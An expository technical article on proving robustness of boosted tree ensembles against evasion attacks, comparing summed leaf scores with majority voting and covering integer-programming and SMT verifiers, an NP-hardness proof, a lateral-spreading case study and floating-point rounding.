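# Verifying boosted tree ensembles: summed leaf scores compared with majority voting

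## How boosted trees add up leaf scores, and how a majority vote differs

A boosted tree ensemble is a machine-learning classifier that runs an input through many small decision trees, adds up the numbers they return, and compares the total with a threshold. It is a standard tool for tabular data, meaning rows of named features such as the age of an account or the number of links in a message. XGBoost is one of the best-known software libraries for such models. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in the paper that introduced it, report that 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog during 2015 used it. Spam filtering and fraud detection are among the uses they list.

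In both of those uses somebody profits from a wrong answer. A spammer can reword a message, and a fraudster can split one payment into two. An *evasion attack* is a change to an input, usually a small one, that makes a classifier return the wrong class. To verify a classifier on an input is to prove that no change up to a stated size can do this. (The word "verifiable" also has an unrelated cryptographic sense: Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, let the owner of an XGBoost model prove that training ran correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing the data or the model.)

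Researchers have fast proofs against evasion for certain forests that decide by majority vote, with one vote per tree. Those proofs do not apply directly to boosted trees, because boosted trees add up leaf scores instead of counting votes.

### One tree, then a sum of trees

A *regression tree* is a decision tree that returns a number. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues define it recursively as either a leaf, which holds a real number $s$, or a node, which holds a feature $f$, a threshold $v$ and two smaller trees. At a node, an input $x$ goes to the left tree if $x_f \le v$ and to the right tree otherwise. This repeats until $x$ reaches a leaf. The number in that leaf is the *leaf score*.

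In their example, the root tests whether $x_1 \le 10$. If so, the left node tests whether $x_2 \le 5$, with a leaf score of 0.2 if true and 0.8 if false. Otherwise, the right node tests whether $x_2 \le 8$, with a leaf score of 0.3 if true and 0.6 if false. The tree therefore returns 0.8 for the input (8, 6) and 0.3 for (12, 7). A tree with a single split, and so two leaves, is a *stump*.

There is also a geometric way to see a tree. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that introduced gradient boosting, writes a tree with $J$ leaves as

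$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j \, \mathbf{1}(x \in R_j),$$

where the regions $R_j$ are disjoint and together cover the whole input space, and $b_j$ is the score in region $j$. Since each split tests one feature against one threshold, each region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Inside a box the tree's output is constant, and at a side it jumps. An attacker who moves an input about inside a box therefore achieves nothing, while the smallest step over a threshold swaps one leaf score for another all at once. There is no slope to follow, as there is in a neural network, and a verifier has to reason about which boxes the attacker can reach.

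An ensemble has $m$ such trees $t_1, \dots, t_m$. The *summed score* of an input is

$$\hat{T}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} t_i(x).$$

The ensemble then applies an *inverse link function* $\iota$ and returns class $+1$ if $\iota(\hat{T}(x)) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the decision threshold, and class $-1$ otherwise. The link function is there to turn the sum into something readable, most often a probability. For the usual classification loss, scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, gives the sigmoid $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the estimated probability of the positive class. (Friedman works on a different scale, on which the sum is half the log-odds and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-2s})$. On both scales a sum of zero means a probability of one half.)

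Calzavara and colleagues place one requirement on $\iota$: it must be monotonically increasing, so that a higher sum always pushes towards the positive class. A verifier can therefore ignore the link function and compare the sum of leaf scores with a threshold. Under the sigmoid, the rule "answer $+1$ if the probability is at least 0.5" is the same as "answer $+1$ if the sum is at least 0". The threshold can also be nonzero. If a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a false alarm, for example, the sensible probability cut-off is 0.1, which corresponds to a sum of about $-2.2$. Libraries also start the sum from a constant base prediction, which can be subtracted from the threshold instead.

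The description above assumes two classes. With $K$ classes, gradient boosting grows $K$ trees in every round and keeps $K$ separate sums. Most of the verification literature covers only two classes, because one can split a larger problem into several "this class or any other" problems.

### Where the leaf scores come from

Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the sum so far, and the usual abbreviation for the result is GBDT, for gradient boosted decision trees. Friedman's procedure needs a *loss function*, which measures how badly a score fits the true class. It starts from the best constant score and then repeats these steps:

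1. For each training input, take the derivative of the loss with respect to the current score and reverse its sign. The result is positive where a higher score would lower the loss.
2. Grow a regression tree that predicts these values as well as possible by least squares. This settles the splits, hence the boxes.
3. In each leaf, choose the constant that most reduces the loss over the training inputs that fall there.
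4. Scale the tree by a *learning rate* and add it to the sum.

With squared error as the loss, the values in step 1 are the residuals, the differences between the true values and the current predictions. For classification, the values are still real numbers, so according to the scikit-learn documentation, the individual trees are regressors even when the ensemble is a classifier.

Chen and Guestrin use the second derivative of the loss as well. Write $g_i$ for the first derivative and $h_i$ for the second derivative at training input $i$, both taken at the current score. Approximating the loss by a parabola, and adding a penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ on the size of each leaf score $w$, they find that a leaf containing a set $I$ of training inputs contributes

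$$\Big(\sum_{i \in I} g_i\Big) w + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{i \in I} h_i + \lambda\Big) w^2$$

to the quantity that training tries to minimise. The minimum of this parabola is at

$$w^{*} = -\frac{\sum_{i \in I} g_i}{\sum_{i \in I} h_i + \lambda},$$

and this is XGBoost's leaf-weight formula.

For the usual log-loss, with the classes coded as 1 and 0 and $p_i$ as the model's current probability of class 1, $g_i = p_i - y_i$ and $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a leaf has ten training inputs, eight of them positive. If the model currently assigns all ten a probability of 0.5, the gradients add up to $-3$ and the second derivatives to 2.5, so the leaf score is $3/3.5$, about $+0.86$. With a hundred inputs in the same proportions, the score would be $30/26$, about $+1.15$, because the penalty $\lambda$ is smaller relative to the sum of the second derivatives.

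Now suppose that the same ten inputs land together in a leaf of a later tree, when the model already assigns them 0.8. The gradients cancel and the leaf score is exactly 0. If earlier trees have overshot to 0.9, the gradients add up to $+1$, the second derivatives to 0.9, and the leaf score is about $-0.53$. The leaf then pushes towards the negative class, even though four out of five of its training inputs are positive, because 0.9 is too high for them. A leaf score roughly indicates the class in the first tree, but in later trees it is a correction whose sign and size depend on all the trees before it. Replacing the leaf scores of a boosted ensemble with their signs and counting those as votes would therefore produce a different classifier, and probably a poor one.

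The same sums of derivatives choose the splits. Write $G$ and $H$ for the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ in a leaf, and let $Q = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, which is large when the gradients in the leaf agree in sign. If a split divides the leaf into two halves whose values of $Q$ are $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, it improves the objective by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q_L + Q_R - Q) - \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a charge for each extra leaf. XGBoost's basic algorithm tries every split on every feature and keeps the best. Nothing in the expression stops different trees from splitting the same feature at nearly the same place, whereas the large-spread condition, on which the fast proofs for voting forests rest, keeps such thresholds well apart.

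The learning rate, $\nu$ in Friedman's notation and $\eta$ in Chen and Guestrin's, is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks every new leaf score before it enters the sum. This leaves room for later trees to improve the fit, but more trees are needed. In a 2001 simulation with 5,000 training inputs and 11-leaf trees, Friedman measured the error of least-squares boosting relative to that of the best constant prediction. The lowest relative error was 0.48 without shrinkage, reached after 15 trees, and 0.32 with a learning rate of 0.125, reached after 146 trees. He could not say why shrinking each step helped so much more than shrinking the finished model. scikit-learn's guide still repeats the advice to use a learning rate of 0.1 or less and many trees. A typical boosted ensemble therefore adds up many small, unequal leaf scores, and a verifier has to account for all of them.

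### Votes, weighted votes and averaged probabilities

A *hard-voting* forest works differently. Each leaf holds a class, each tree names the class of the leaf that the input reaches, and the class named most often wins. This is the rule that Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, adopt for their fast verification method, with an odd number of trees so that two classes can never tie. (Software has to settle ties somehow. The voting classifier in scikit-learn picks the tied class that comes first in sort order.)

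Hard majority voting is the special case of the summed score in which every leaf that predicts the positive class has a leaf score of $+1$, every other leaf has $-1$, and the threshold is 0. The sum is then positive exactly when more than half of the trees vote for the positive class.

*Weighted voting* relaxes this a little by letting some trees count for more than others. In the older form of boosting that Friedman set out to generalise, the trees are usually classification trees, and the ensemble computes $\sum_m \beta_m h_m(x)$, where $\beta_m$ is the weight of tree $m$. If $h_m$ returns $+1$ or $-1$, every leaf of tree $m$ has a score of $+\beta_m$ or $-\beta_m$, so all its scores have the same magnitude. The leaf scores of a gradient-boosted tree can differ in magnitude, so one leaf may shift the sum by 0.9 and its neighbour by 0.02.

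Instead of voting, a forest can average probabilities, where tree $i$ returns the share $p_i$ of positive training inputs in the leaf that the input reaches. With a cut-off of one half, the forest predicts $+1$ when $\sum_i (p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}) \ge 0$, which is a sum of leaf scores $p_i - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The result can differ from a majority vote. If three trees return 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, two of the three predict the negative class, but the average is about 0.57, so the forest predicts the positive class.

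| Rule | Leaf score, with the threshold at 0 |
|---|---|
| Hard majority voting | $+1$ or $-1$ |
| Weighted voting | $+\beta_m$ or $-\beta_m$, one weight for each tree |
| Averaged probabilities | $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, between $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ |
| Gradient boosting | any real number, different from leaf to leaf |

Some random forests take a majority vote and others average probabilities, but people often use "random forest" and "majority vote" as if one implied the other, which can cause confusion in verification. In the original 2001 random forest, each tree votes for a single class. The scikit-learn implementation averages the trees' probabilities instead, as its documentation states, although a few lines later, in a comparison with boosting, the same guide describes random forests as using a majority vote. Many of the random forests in use therefore belong with the summed models. How much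 the difference matters depends on the depth of the trees. In a fully grown tree, nearly every leaf contains training inputs of only one class, so the probabilities are 0 or 1 and averaging them amounts to counting votes. In a forest with a depth limit, the probabilities take values in between, and a verifier built for hard votes would be checking a different classifier. Calzavara and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that existing frameworks may combine trees in more sophisticated ways. They train their forests with their own algorithm, so they can choose majority voting.

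Votes are a special case of sums, so a method that verifies every summed model also verifies every hard-voting forest, and a proof that voting forests are hard to verify also applies to summed models. Neither implication necessarily holds in reverse. For example, a fast method for voting forests may rely on all votes having equal weight, but the leaf scores in boosted trees can differ in size.

### Robustness, norms and the budget

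A classifier is *stable* on an input if no change available to the attacker alters its answer. Stability alone is a weak requirement, since a classifier that gives the same answer to every input is always stable. A classifier is *robust* on an input if it is stable on that input and classifies it correctly. Misclassified inputs therefore count as non-robust, so a model's robustness on a test set, the share of test inputs on which it is robust, can never exceed its accuracy.

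Robustness is a property of a single input, so some authors call it local robustness. If a verifier proves robustness on 90% of a test set, the proofs hold only for those inputs. For new inputs, the 90% is an estimate, as test accuracy is.

What the attacker can do comes down to two choices: how to measure the size of a change, and how large a change to allow. Writing $\|\cdot\|_p$ for the measure and $k$ for the *budget*, the attacker may replace $x$ by any $z$ with

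$$\|z - x\|_p \le k.$$

Four measures, or norms, recur in the literature. The change $(1.6,\ 1.6,\ 0)$, which raises each of two features by 1.6 and leaves a third alone, gives a different number under each:

- $L_0$ counts the features that change, by whatever amount: 2.
- $L_1$ adds up the sizes of the changes: 3.2.
- $L_2$ is the straight-line distance: $\sqrt{1.6^2 + 1.6^2}$, about 2.26.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any one feature: 1.6.

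The choice of norm greatly affects what an attacker can do. Under $L_\infty$ each feature has its own limit, so changing one feature does not reduce how much the others can change. Under $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ all features share one budget, so the attacker must decide how to divide it. Which norm is realistic depends on the application. For example, $L_\infty$ suits slight noise on every sensor reading, and $L_0$ suits a fraudster who can falsify two fields of a form. A norm also treats a change of 1 as the same size in every feature, so a budget means little without knowing how the features are scaled.

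### Sound and exact verifiers

A single classification tree is easy to verify. A leaf is *reachable* if some change within the attacker's budget can move the input into it, so one lists the reachable leaves and checks that they all name the right class. Many trees are harder to verify because the same changed input goes through all of them. Leaf A of one tree and leaf B of another may each be reachable even though no single change reaches both. Having to work out which combinations of leaves are possible makes the general problem NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every instance and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

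A verifier can respond by giving up some precision. A *sound* verifier never calls a non-robust input robust, but it may raise false alarms, so when it fails to prove robustness, an attack may or may not exist. An *exact* verifier classifies both robust and non-robust inputs correctly, given enough time. (The 2023 paper on voting forests uses the terms "incomplete" and "complete", and the later paper on boosted ensembles uses "approximate" and "exact".) Security requires soundness because a false proof leaves a vulnerability that nobody is looking for, whereas a false alarm makes a model look weaker than it is. Trying many attacks can prove that an input is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove robustness unless the search was exhaustive.

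Experimenters limit how long an exact verifier can spend on each input, and it returns "unknown" if it runs out of time. If it proves 80 out of 100 inputs robust, finds attacks on 5 and times out on 15, the model's robustness is between 80% and 95%. This interval widens as the models grow.

### One set of trees, two verdicts

An example with three stumps shows how much the two rules can differ. The features take values in steps of 0.1, the input is $(0, 0, 0)$ with true class $+1$, and the decision threshold is 0.

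| Tree | Test | Leaf score if true | Leaf score if false | Smallest change that crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1 \le 1.5$ | $+0.5$ | $-0.1$ | 1.6 |
| 2 | $x_2 \le 1.5$ | $+0.5$ | $-0.1$ | 1.6 |
| 3 | $x_3 \le 2.5$ | $+1.0$ | $-1.5$ | 2.6 |

The input's leaf scores sum to $0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.0$. For comparison, suppose a hard-voting forest uses the same three trees, with each tree voting the sign of its leaf score. All three trees vote $+1$. Both classifiers are correct by a comfortable margin.

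If the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of $k = 2$, every feature can move by up to 2, so the attacker can raise $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 1.6 at the same time. Trees 1 and 2 then change their votes, and the voting forest outputs $-1$ by two votes to one. The summed score drops only to $-0.1 - 0.1 + 1.0 = 0.8$. This is the lowest sum the attacker can reach, because crossing tree 3's threshold takes a change of 2.6. The sum stays positive, so only the summed classifier is robust on this input.

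Now suppose the attacker has an $L_1$ budget of $k = 2.6$. Flipping two votes would take at least $1.6 + 1.6 = 3.2$, so at most one vote changes and the voting forest still outputs $+1$. But the attacker can use the whole budget on $x_3$. Tree 3 then returns $-1.5$, the sum becomes $0.5 + 0.5 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the summed classifier misclassifies the input. This time only the voting forest is robust. Even with identical splits and the same input, proving that one classifier is robust does not prove that the other is.

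The smallest budget that defeats each classifier shows the same thing norm by norm:

| Norm | Smallest budget that flips the vote | Smallest budget that flips the summed score |
|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 2 features | 1 feature |
| $L_1$ | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| $L_2$ | about 2.26 | 2.6 |
| $L_\infty$ | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The summed classifier is easier to attack under $L_0$ and $L_1$, and the voting forest is easier to attack under $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. This example does not show that either rule is more robust in general, because different leaf scores would give a different table.

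The example also shows how a crude but sound verifier can raise a false alarm. Such a verifier might send each tree to its worst reachable leaf without checking whether one change can reach all of those leaves together. Under the $L_1$ budget of 2.6, the attacker can cross any one of the three thresholds, but only one. The verifier would still count three lost votes and raise a false alarm about the voting forest. Applied to the summed score under the $L_\infty$ budget of 2, the same method gives 0.8 and correctly proves robustness.

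The three trees test three different features, so no attack on one tree can undo an attack on another. The conflicts between trees that make the general problem hard are absent, and the large-spread condition holds trivially. The attacker's best strategy still depends on the rule. Under majority voting, every flipped tree counts equally, so the attacker should start with the trees that need the smallest perturbation and continue until the majority changes or the budget runs out. When scores are summed, the attacker must weigh the perturbation each tree needs against how much it would lower the sum. Calzavara and colleagues describe this as a choice between trees with higher scores that are difficult to subvert and trees with lower scores that are easy to manipulate. In the example, using 1.6 units of $L_1$ budget on tree 1 lowers the sum by 0.6, while using 2.6 units on tree 3 lowers it by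 2.5. An attacker with 2.6 units who started with tree 1, which needs the least, would lower the sum to 1.4 and have 1.0 left, too little to attack another tree, and so would miss the successful attack on tree 3.

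## Exact verification with integer programming and logic solvers

An exact verifier has to account for every combination of leaves that a single changed input can reach. General-purpose solvers for mixed-integer programs, or for logical formulas that contain arithmetic, can do this search. Both kinds of solver work on any tree ensemble but can take very long on a large one. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the integer program for summed scores and proved that no exact method can be fast on every ensemble unless P = NP.

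### The hardness proof, for sums and for votes

The theorem concerns whether a tree ensemble with summed score $f$ has any input with $f(x) > 0$, a question that looks simpler than robustness. One can check a proposed input quickly by running it through the trees, but deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. The proof reduces 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, to this question.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. For a formula with $n$ clauses, the construction goes as follows.

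1. Create one feature for each variable, and read $x_i > 0.5$ as "true" and anything else as "false".
2. For each clause, build a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. In the example it is the path with $x_0$ false, $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false.
3. Give the leaf at the end of that path a leaf score of $-n$, and every other leaf $+1$.

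If an assignment makes all the clauses true, every tree returns $+1$ and the summed score is $n$. If any clause is false, the sum is at most $-n + (n-1) = -1$. The sum can therefore be positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

To extend this to robustness, take any assignment as the input. If its sum is positive, it satisfies the formula, and the 3-SAT instance is solved. Otherwise the ensemble outputs $-1$. Let that be the true class, and choose a budget large enough to reach every other assignment, such as $k = 1$ under $L_\infty$. The input is then robust exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

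This proof does not cover hard majority voting, because it relies on one leaf outweighing all the other trees combined. If each clause tree votes $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, the forest outputs $+1$ whenever more than half of the clauses are true, which is easy to arrange. Adding $n-1$ constant trees, each a single leaf voting $-1$, repairs the proof and gives an odd total of $2n-1$ trees. When all the clauses are true, the positive class wins by $n$ votes to $n-1$. When at least one is false, it gets at most $n-1$ votes and loses. For example, a formula with 13 clauses needs 12 constant trees, and the forest outputs $+1$ only when the vote is 13 to 12.

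Verification is therefore NP-hard in general under both rules, and Calzavara and colleagues were right to cite the theorem for voting forests in 2023. In both constructions, the difficulty comes from variables that appear in many clauses. Every tree that tests $x_1$, for example, uses the same threshold, 0.5, which is as far as an ensemble can be from meeting the large-spread condition.

### The integer program

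A hardness theorem is about the worst case, and trained ensembles may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that finds the smallest successful attack on a given input $x$. It describes the changed input $x'$ with these variables:

- For each distinct split condition $x'_f \le v$, a binary variable $p$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Trees that contain the same condition share the variable.
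- For each leaf, a variable $l$ between 0 and 1 equals 1 if $x'$ reaches that leaf.
- Under $L_\infty$ only, a variable $b$ stands for the largest change to any feature.

Four groups of constraints tie the variables together. First, if the thresholds on one feature are $v_1 < \dots < v_K$, then

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K,$$

because a value below $v_1$ is also below $v_2$. Second, the leaf variables of each tree add up to 1. Third, the leaves must agree with the splits. At the root of a tree, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to $p_{\text{root}}$. At a lower node, the rule is

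$$\sum_{\text{true side}} l \;\le\; p_{\text{node}} \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{false side}} l,$$

with inequalities because the input may never come to that node, in which case both sums are 0 and the tree leaves $p_{\text{node}}$ free. Fourth, the attack has to succeed. If the true class is $+1$, the threshold is 0 and $s_j$ is the score of leaf $j$, this means $\sum_j s_j l_j < 0$.

Only the $p$ variables need to be declared as whole numbers. Once they are 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to 0 or 1 as well, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

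The program minimises the size of the change. All values of a feature between two neighbouring thresholds lead to the same leaves, so the attacker should pick the one nearest to the original value. Each interval therefore has a fixed distance from the original value, and the objective can be a weighted sum of the $p$ variables. The weights are distances for $L_1$, squared distances for $L_2$, and 0 or 1 for $L_0$. For $L_\infty$, the program instead minimises $b$, an upper bound on the distance for every feature. A correctly classified input is robust exactly when the minimum change exceeds the largest change allowed.

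For the three-stump example, with input $(0,0,0)$ and the $L_1$ norm, write $l_i^T$ and $l_i^F$ for the "true" and "false" leaves of tree $i$. The full program is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & 1.6(1-p_1) + 1.6(1-p_2) + 2.6(1-p_3)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & l_i^T = p_i, \quad l_i^F = 1 - p_i \qquad (i = 1,2,3)\\
& 0.5\,l_1^T - 0.1\,l_1^F + 0.5\,l_2^T - 0.1\,l_2^F + 1.0\,l_3^T - 1.5\,l_3^F \le -0.1\\
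& p_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad 0 \le l_i^T,\, l_i^F \le 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand side is $-0.1$ because solvers do not accept strict inequalities and these leaf scores can only add up to multiples of 0.1. Substituting the $p$ variables for the leaves reduces the last constraint on the scores to

$$0.6\,p_1 + 0.6\,p_2 + 2.5\,p_3 \le 1.6.$$

This forces $p_3 = 0$ and lets the other two stay at 1, so the smallest attack costs 2.6.

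There is no ordering constraint because the three stumps test different features. If a fourth stump tested $x_1 \le 3.0$, it would add a variable $p_4$ and the constraint $p_1 \le p_4$, which rules out an input that is below 1.5 for tree 1 and above 3.0 for tree 4. The term for changing the first feature would become $1.6(1-p_1) + 1.5(1-p_4)$, which is 0 if the value crosses neither threshold, 1.6 if it crosses only the first and 3.1 if it crosses both.

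To verify the voting forest, replace the leaf scores by $+1$ and $-1$. The constraint on the scores becomes

$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 \le 1,$$

meaning that at most one tree may keep its vote, and the rest of the program stays as it was. The minimum is now 3.2. With the other norms as objectives, the two versions also reproduce the remaining smallest budgets for this example.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) uses the same substitution in a different setting. It has one leaf-selection program for both boosted trees and random forests, and only the leaf weights differ. Kantchelian and colleagues also used their program on both kinds of model, although their scikit-learn forest averaged probabilities instead of counting votes.

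In 2015, they tested models that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth 4, and the commercial solver Gurobi found optimal attacks on it for 100 test images. Under all four norms, the two tree ensembles could be fooled with smaller changes than any of the other models, which included linear classifiers and a neural network. They then trained a hardened model by adding an attacked copy of every training image in each round of boosting, with at most 28 of its 784 pixels changed. On this model, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, the solver was still branching after a day on a six-core machine.

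They therefore reported the best attack found within an hour. This is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest attack, so their claim that the hardened model resists $L_0$ attacks best of all depends on the solver's failure to find smaller ones. Their finding that the model had become easier to attack under the other three norms is firmer, because each attack found proves that an attack of that size exists. Ten years later, Calzavara and colleagues found that the program still exceeded a ten-second limit on more than 90% of inputs to a boosted web-spam model.

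### The same search as a logical formula

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, takes a formula built from "and", "or", "not" and arithmetic comparisons. It either finds values that make the formula true or determines that none exist. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) used the SMT solver Z3 to build VeriGB, a verifier for boosted trees.

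Their encoding works upwards from the leaves. A leaf becomes the list of conditions on its path, joined by "and", together with the statement that the tree's output $w_i$ equals the leaf score. A tree is its leaves joined by "or". The first stump of the example becomes

$$(x'_1 \le 1.5 \,\wedge\, w_1 = 0.5) \;\vee\; (x'_1 > 1.5 \,\wedge\, w_1 = -0.1).$$

The formula for the ensemble joins the formulas for its trees with "and" and adds the equation $\mathit{out} = w_1 + w_2 + w_3$. The full formula also includes the limits on the attacker and the condition for a successful attack, $\mathit{out} < 0$. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 2, no values satisfy the formula, which proves that the input is robust. With an $L_1$ budget of 2.6, the input $(0, 0, 2.6)$ satisfies it. The formula needs no ordering constraints, because the arithmetic part of the solver detects that $x'_1$ cannot be below 1.5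 and above 3.0 at once. Each run gives a yes or no answer for one budget, so finding the smallest successful attack takes repeated runs.

To save time, before solving, VeriGB also deletes every leaf that the attacker's allowed changes to the input cannot reach. When there are several classes, each with its own sum, it checks whether any other class's sum can exceed the predicted class's sum, running a separate check for each class in parallel.

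The integer program could already verify gradient boosted models, since it proves robustness when the smallest successful attack is larger than the budget. Einziger and colleagues overlook this when they present their work as the first such verification, but their measurements are useful because they varied the size of the ensemble systematically. The table below gives the share of 200 handwritten digits, in ten classes, for which Z3 did not reach an answer within ten minutes. The attacker could change each pixel by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

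| Tree depth | 20 trees | 50 trees | 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 0% | 8.5% | 60% |

For the largest model, VeriGB proved stability on 15% of the images and found attacks on 25%, so the true share of stable images was between 15% and 75%. Timeouts did not depend on model size alone. On colour images of traffic signs, with 43 classes and about four times as many features, only 1% of the checks timed out even for large models.

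### Checking a whole input space: the lateral-spreading study

VeriGB examines the neighbourhood of one input at a time. The same kind of formula can cover the entire input space if a different condition replaces the budget. Kumar (2026) did this in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* for models that predict lateral spreading, the permanent sideways movement of ground towards a riverbank or another open face after an earthquake liquefies the soil. The data describe 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake by four features: groundwater depth, distance to the open face, slope and peak ground acceleration, a measure of shaking strength.

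The main model is an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees with 2,380 leaves and a test accuracy of 82.5%. Kumar wrote each tree as nested if-then-else expressions, added them up, and used Z3 to look for violations of four specifications:

- **A.** Where groundwater is deeper than 5 m, the model does not predict spreading.
- **B.** Stronger shaking never lowers the summed score.
- **C.** More than 2.5 km from an open face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model does not predict spreading.
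- **D.** The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

The model violated all four, and Z3 found each violation within a second. It found the violation of specification C in 0.19 s. At a distance of 2.501 km and shaking of 0.33 g, the summed score was $+0.169$, a predicted probability of 54%. Kumar had also tested the model on a grid with 200 values for each feature, or 1.6 billion inputs. That test took 184 s and found no violation of C.

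The grid missed the violation, which lies between 2.500 and 2.505 km, because the nearest grid values are about 2.496 and 2.513 km. A tester who placed points just beyond the 2.5 km limit might well have found it, and an error in a strip five metres wide is small. But a grid can prove that there is no violation only if it has a point in every box on which the summed score is constant. The 100 trees contain 2,280 splits, which would cut the input space into about $10^{11}$ boxes if they were spread evenly over four features with no repeats.

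Kumar then retrained the model with monotone constraints, an XGBoost option that forces the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Accuracy fell to 69.3%. Specification B now held, but A, C and D still failed. Proving B directly took 480 s because the formula needs two copies of the ensemble, one for each strength of shaking. Kumar also found a much faster proof, which checks that each tree is non-decreasing and then uses the fact that a sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing. Checking all 100 trees took 0.6 s. Robustness can't in general be proved by checking trees separately, because the summed score can stay above its threshold even when many trees' scores fall.

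Every sub-second answer about a whole XGBoost ensemble was a counterexample. The only proof that a whole XGBoost ensemble had no violation took 480 s. Finding one bad input can be much easier than excluding all of them, so these times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove A or C for a model that satisfied it. Finding a violation could also be slow. The search for a violation of C took 1,331 s for an explainable boosting machine, a boosted model that adds up lookup tables over one or two features. The models had only four features, and Kumar expects models with more features to need approximate methods.

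### Why real-valued sums slow the solvers down

An integer-programming solver starts from a *relaxation*, an easier problem in which the binary variables may take fractional values. The relaxation's minimum is never above the true minimum, so if it exceeds the budget, the input is robust and the solver can stop. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, sets it to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process for each case.

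In the three-stump example under $L_1$, the relaxation for the summed score sets $p_3 = 0.16$. It reaches tree 3's bad leaf to the extent of 84% and needs only 84% of the perturbation, about 2.18, whereas the true minimum is 2.6. This bound is enough to verify robustness for a budget of 2, but for a budget of 2.5 the solver has to branch. The relaxation for the voting forest gives 3.2 without branching, with every $p$ at 0 or 1. When all the trees have equal weight and test different features, fractional attacks have no advantage over whole ones. Unequal leaf scores create the gap, and in a large ensemble the relaxation can blend leaves in many trees at the same time.

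Logic solvers have a related problem. They fix conditions step by step and backtrack when they reach a contradiction, but a constraint on a sum of 100 terms seldom produces one early. After the solver has fixed the outputs of 60 trees, the other 40 may still be able to move the total to either side of the threshold. Real-valued scores also let the solver merge fewer cases, because $m$ stumps with unequal scores can produce $2^m$ different totals, compared with only $m+1$ for the votes of $m$ trees.

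It is unclear how much of the running time these effects explain. Conflicts between trees also slow down verification of voting forests, and none of these experiments timed the same splits under both rules.

### Rounding

The encodings describe sums of exact real numbers, but XGBoost computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and rounds after every addition. A property proved for the exact sum can therefore fail for the sum XGBoost computes.

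For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add the leaf scores $-1.00$, $-0.004$, $-0.004$ and $+1.00$ in that order. The exact sum is $-0.008$, which gives class $-1$ with a threshold of 0. But the machine rounds $-1.004$ to $-1.00$ after adding each small score, so its final total is 0, which gives class $+1$. If it starts from $+1.00$ and adds $-1.00$ last, it gets $-0.008$ and the right class. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would approve class $-1$ for an input on which the deployed model, adding in the first order, returns $+1$.

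In practice the rounding errors are small. *TreeWalker* (2026), which describes an engine for running tree ensembles, audits 292 XGBoost models on 117,096 rows of data. XGBoost's total differed from the correctly rounded total on every row, by at most $3.95 \times 10^{-5}$. An error of that size matters only when the worst sum an attacker can reach is almost exactly at the threshold, but exact verifiers are meant to decide such close cases correctly.

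The order of the additions matters too. For neural networks, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that bounds computed with one order of addition can exclude the output that another order produces. The TreeWalker engine rearranges the trees by default and adds in 64-bit arithmetic, so a proof tailored to XGBoost's own rounding may not hold when TreeWalker runs the model. In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that a verifier and the software it checks must use the same precision and prediction formula. Their tool uses the same 32-bit arithmetic as the libraries it supports.

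Kumar took some of these precautions by rounding thresholds and features to 32 bits, including the constant base score, and running every counterexample through the real XGBoost model. Running the counterexamples can expose false alarms but not false proofs, because when the solver reports a proof there is no input to run. Integer-programming solvers also introduce a numerical tolerance. Kantchelian and colleagues pushed values past a threshold by $10^{-4}$, roughly the solver's numerical precision, so the verdict could be wrong for an input whose smallest successful attack is that close to the budget.

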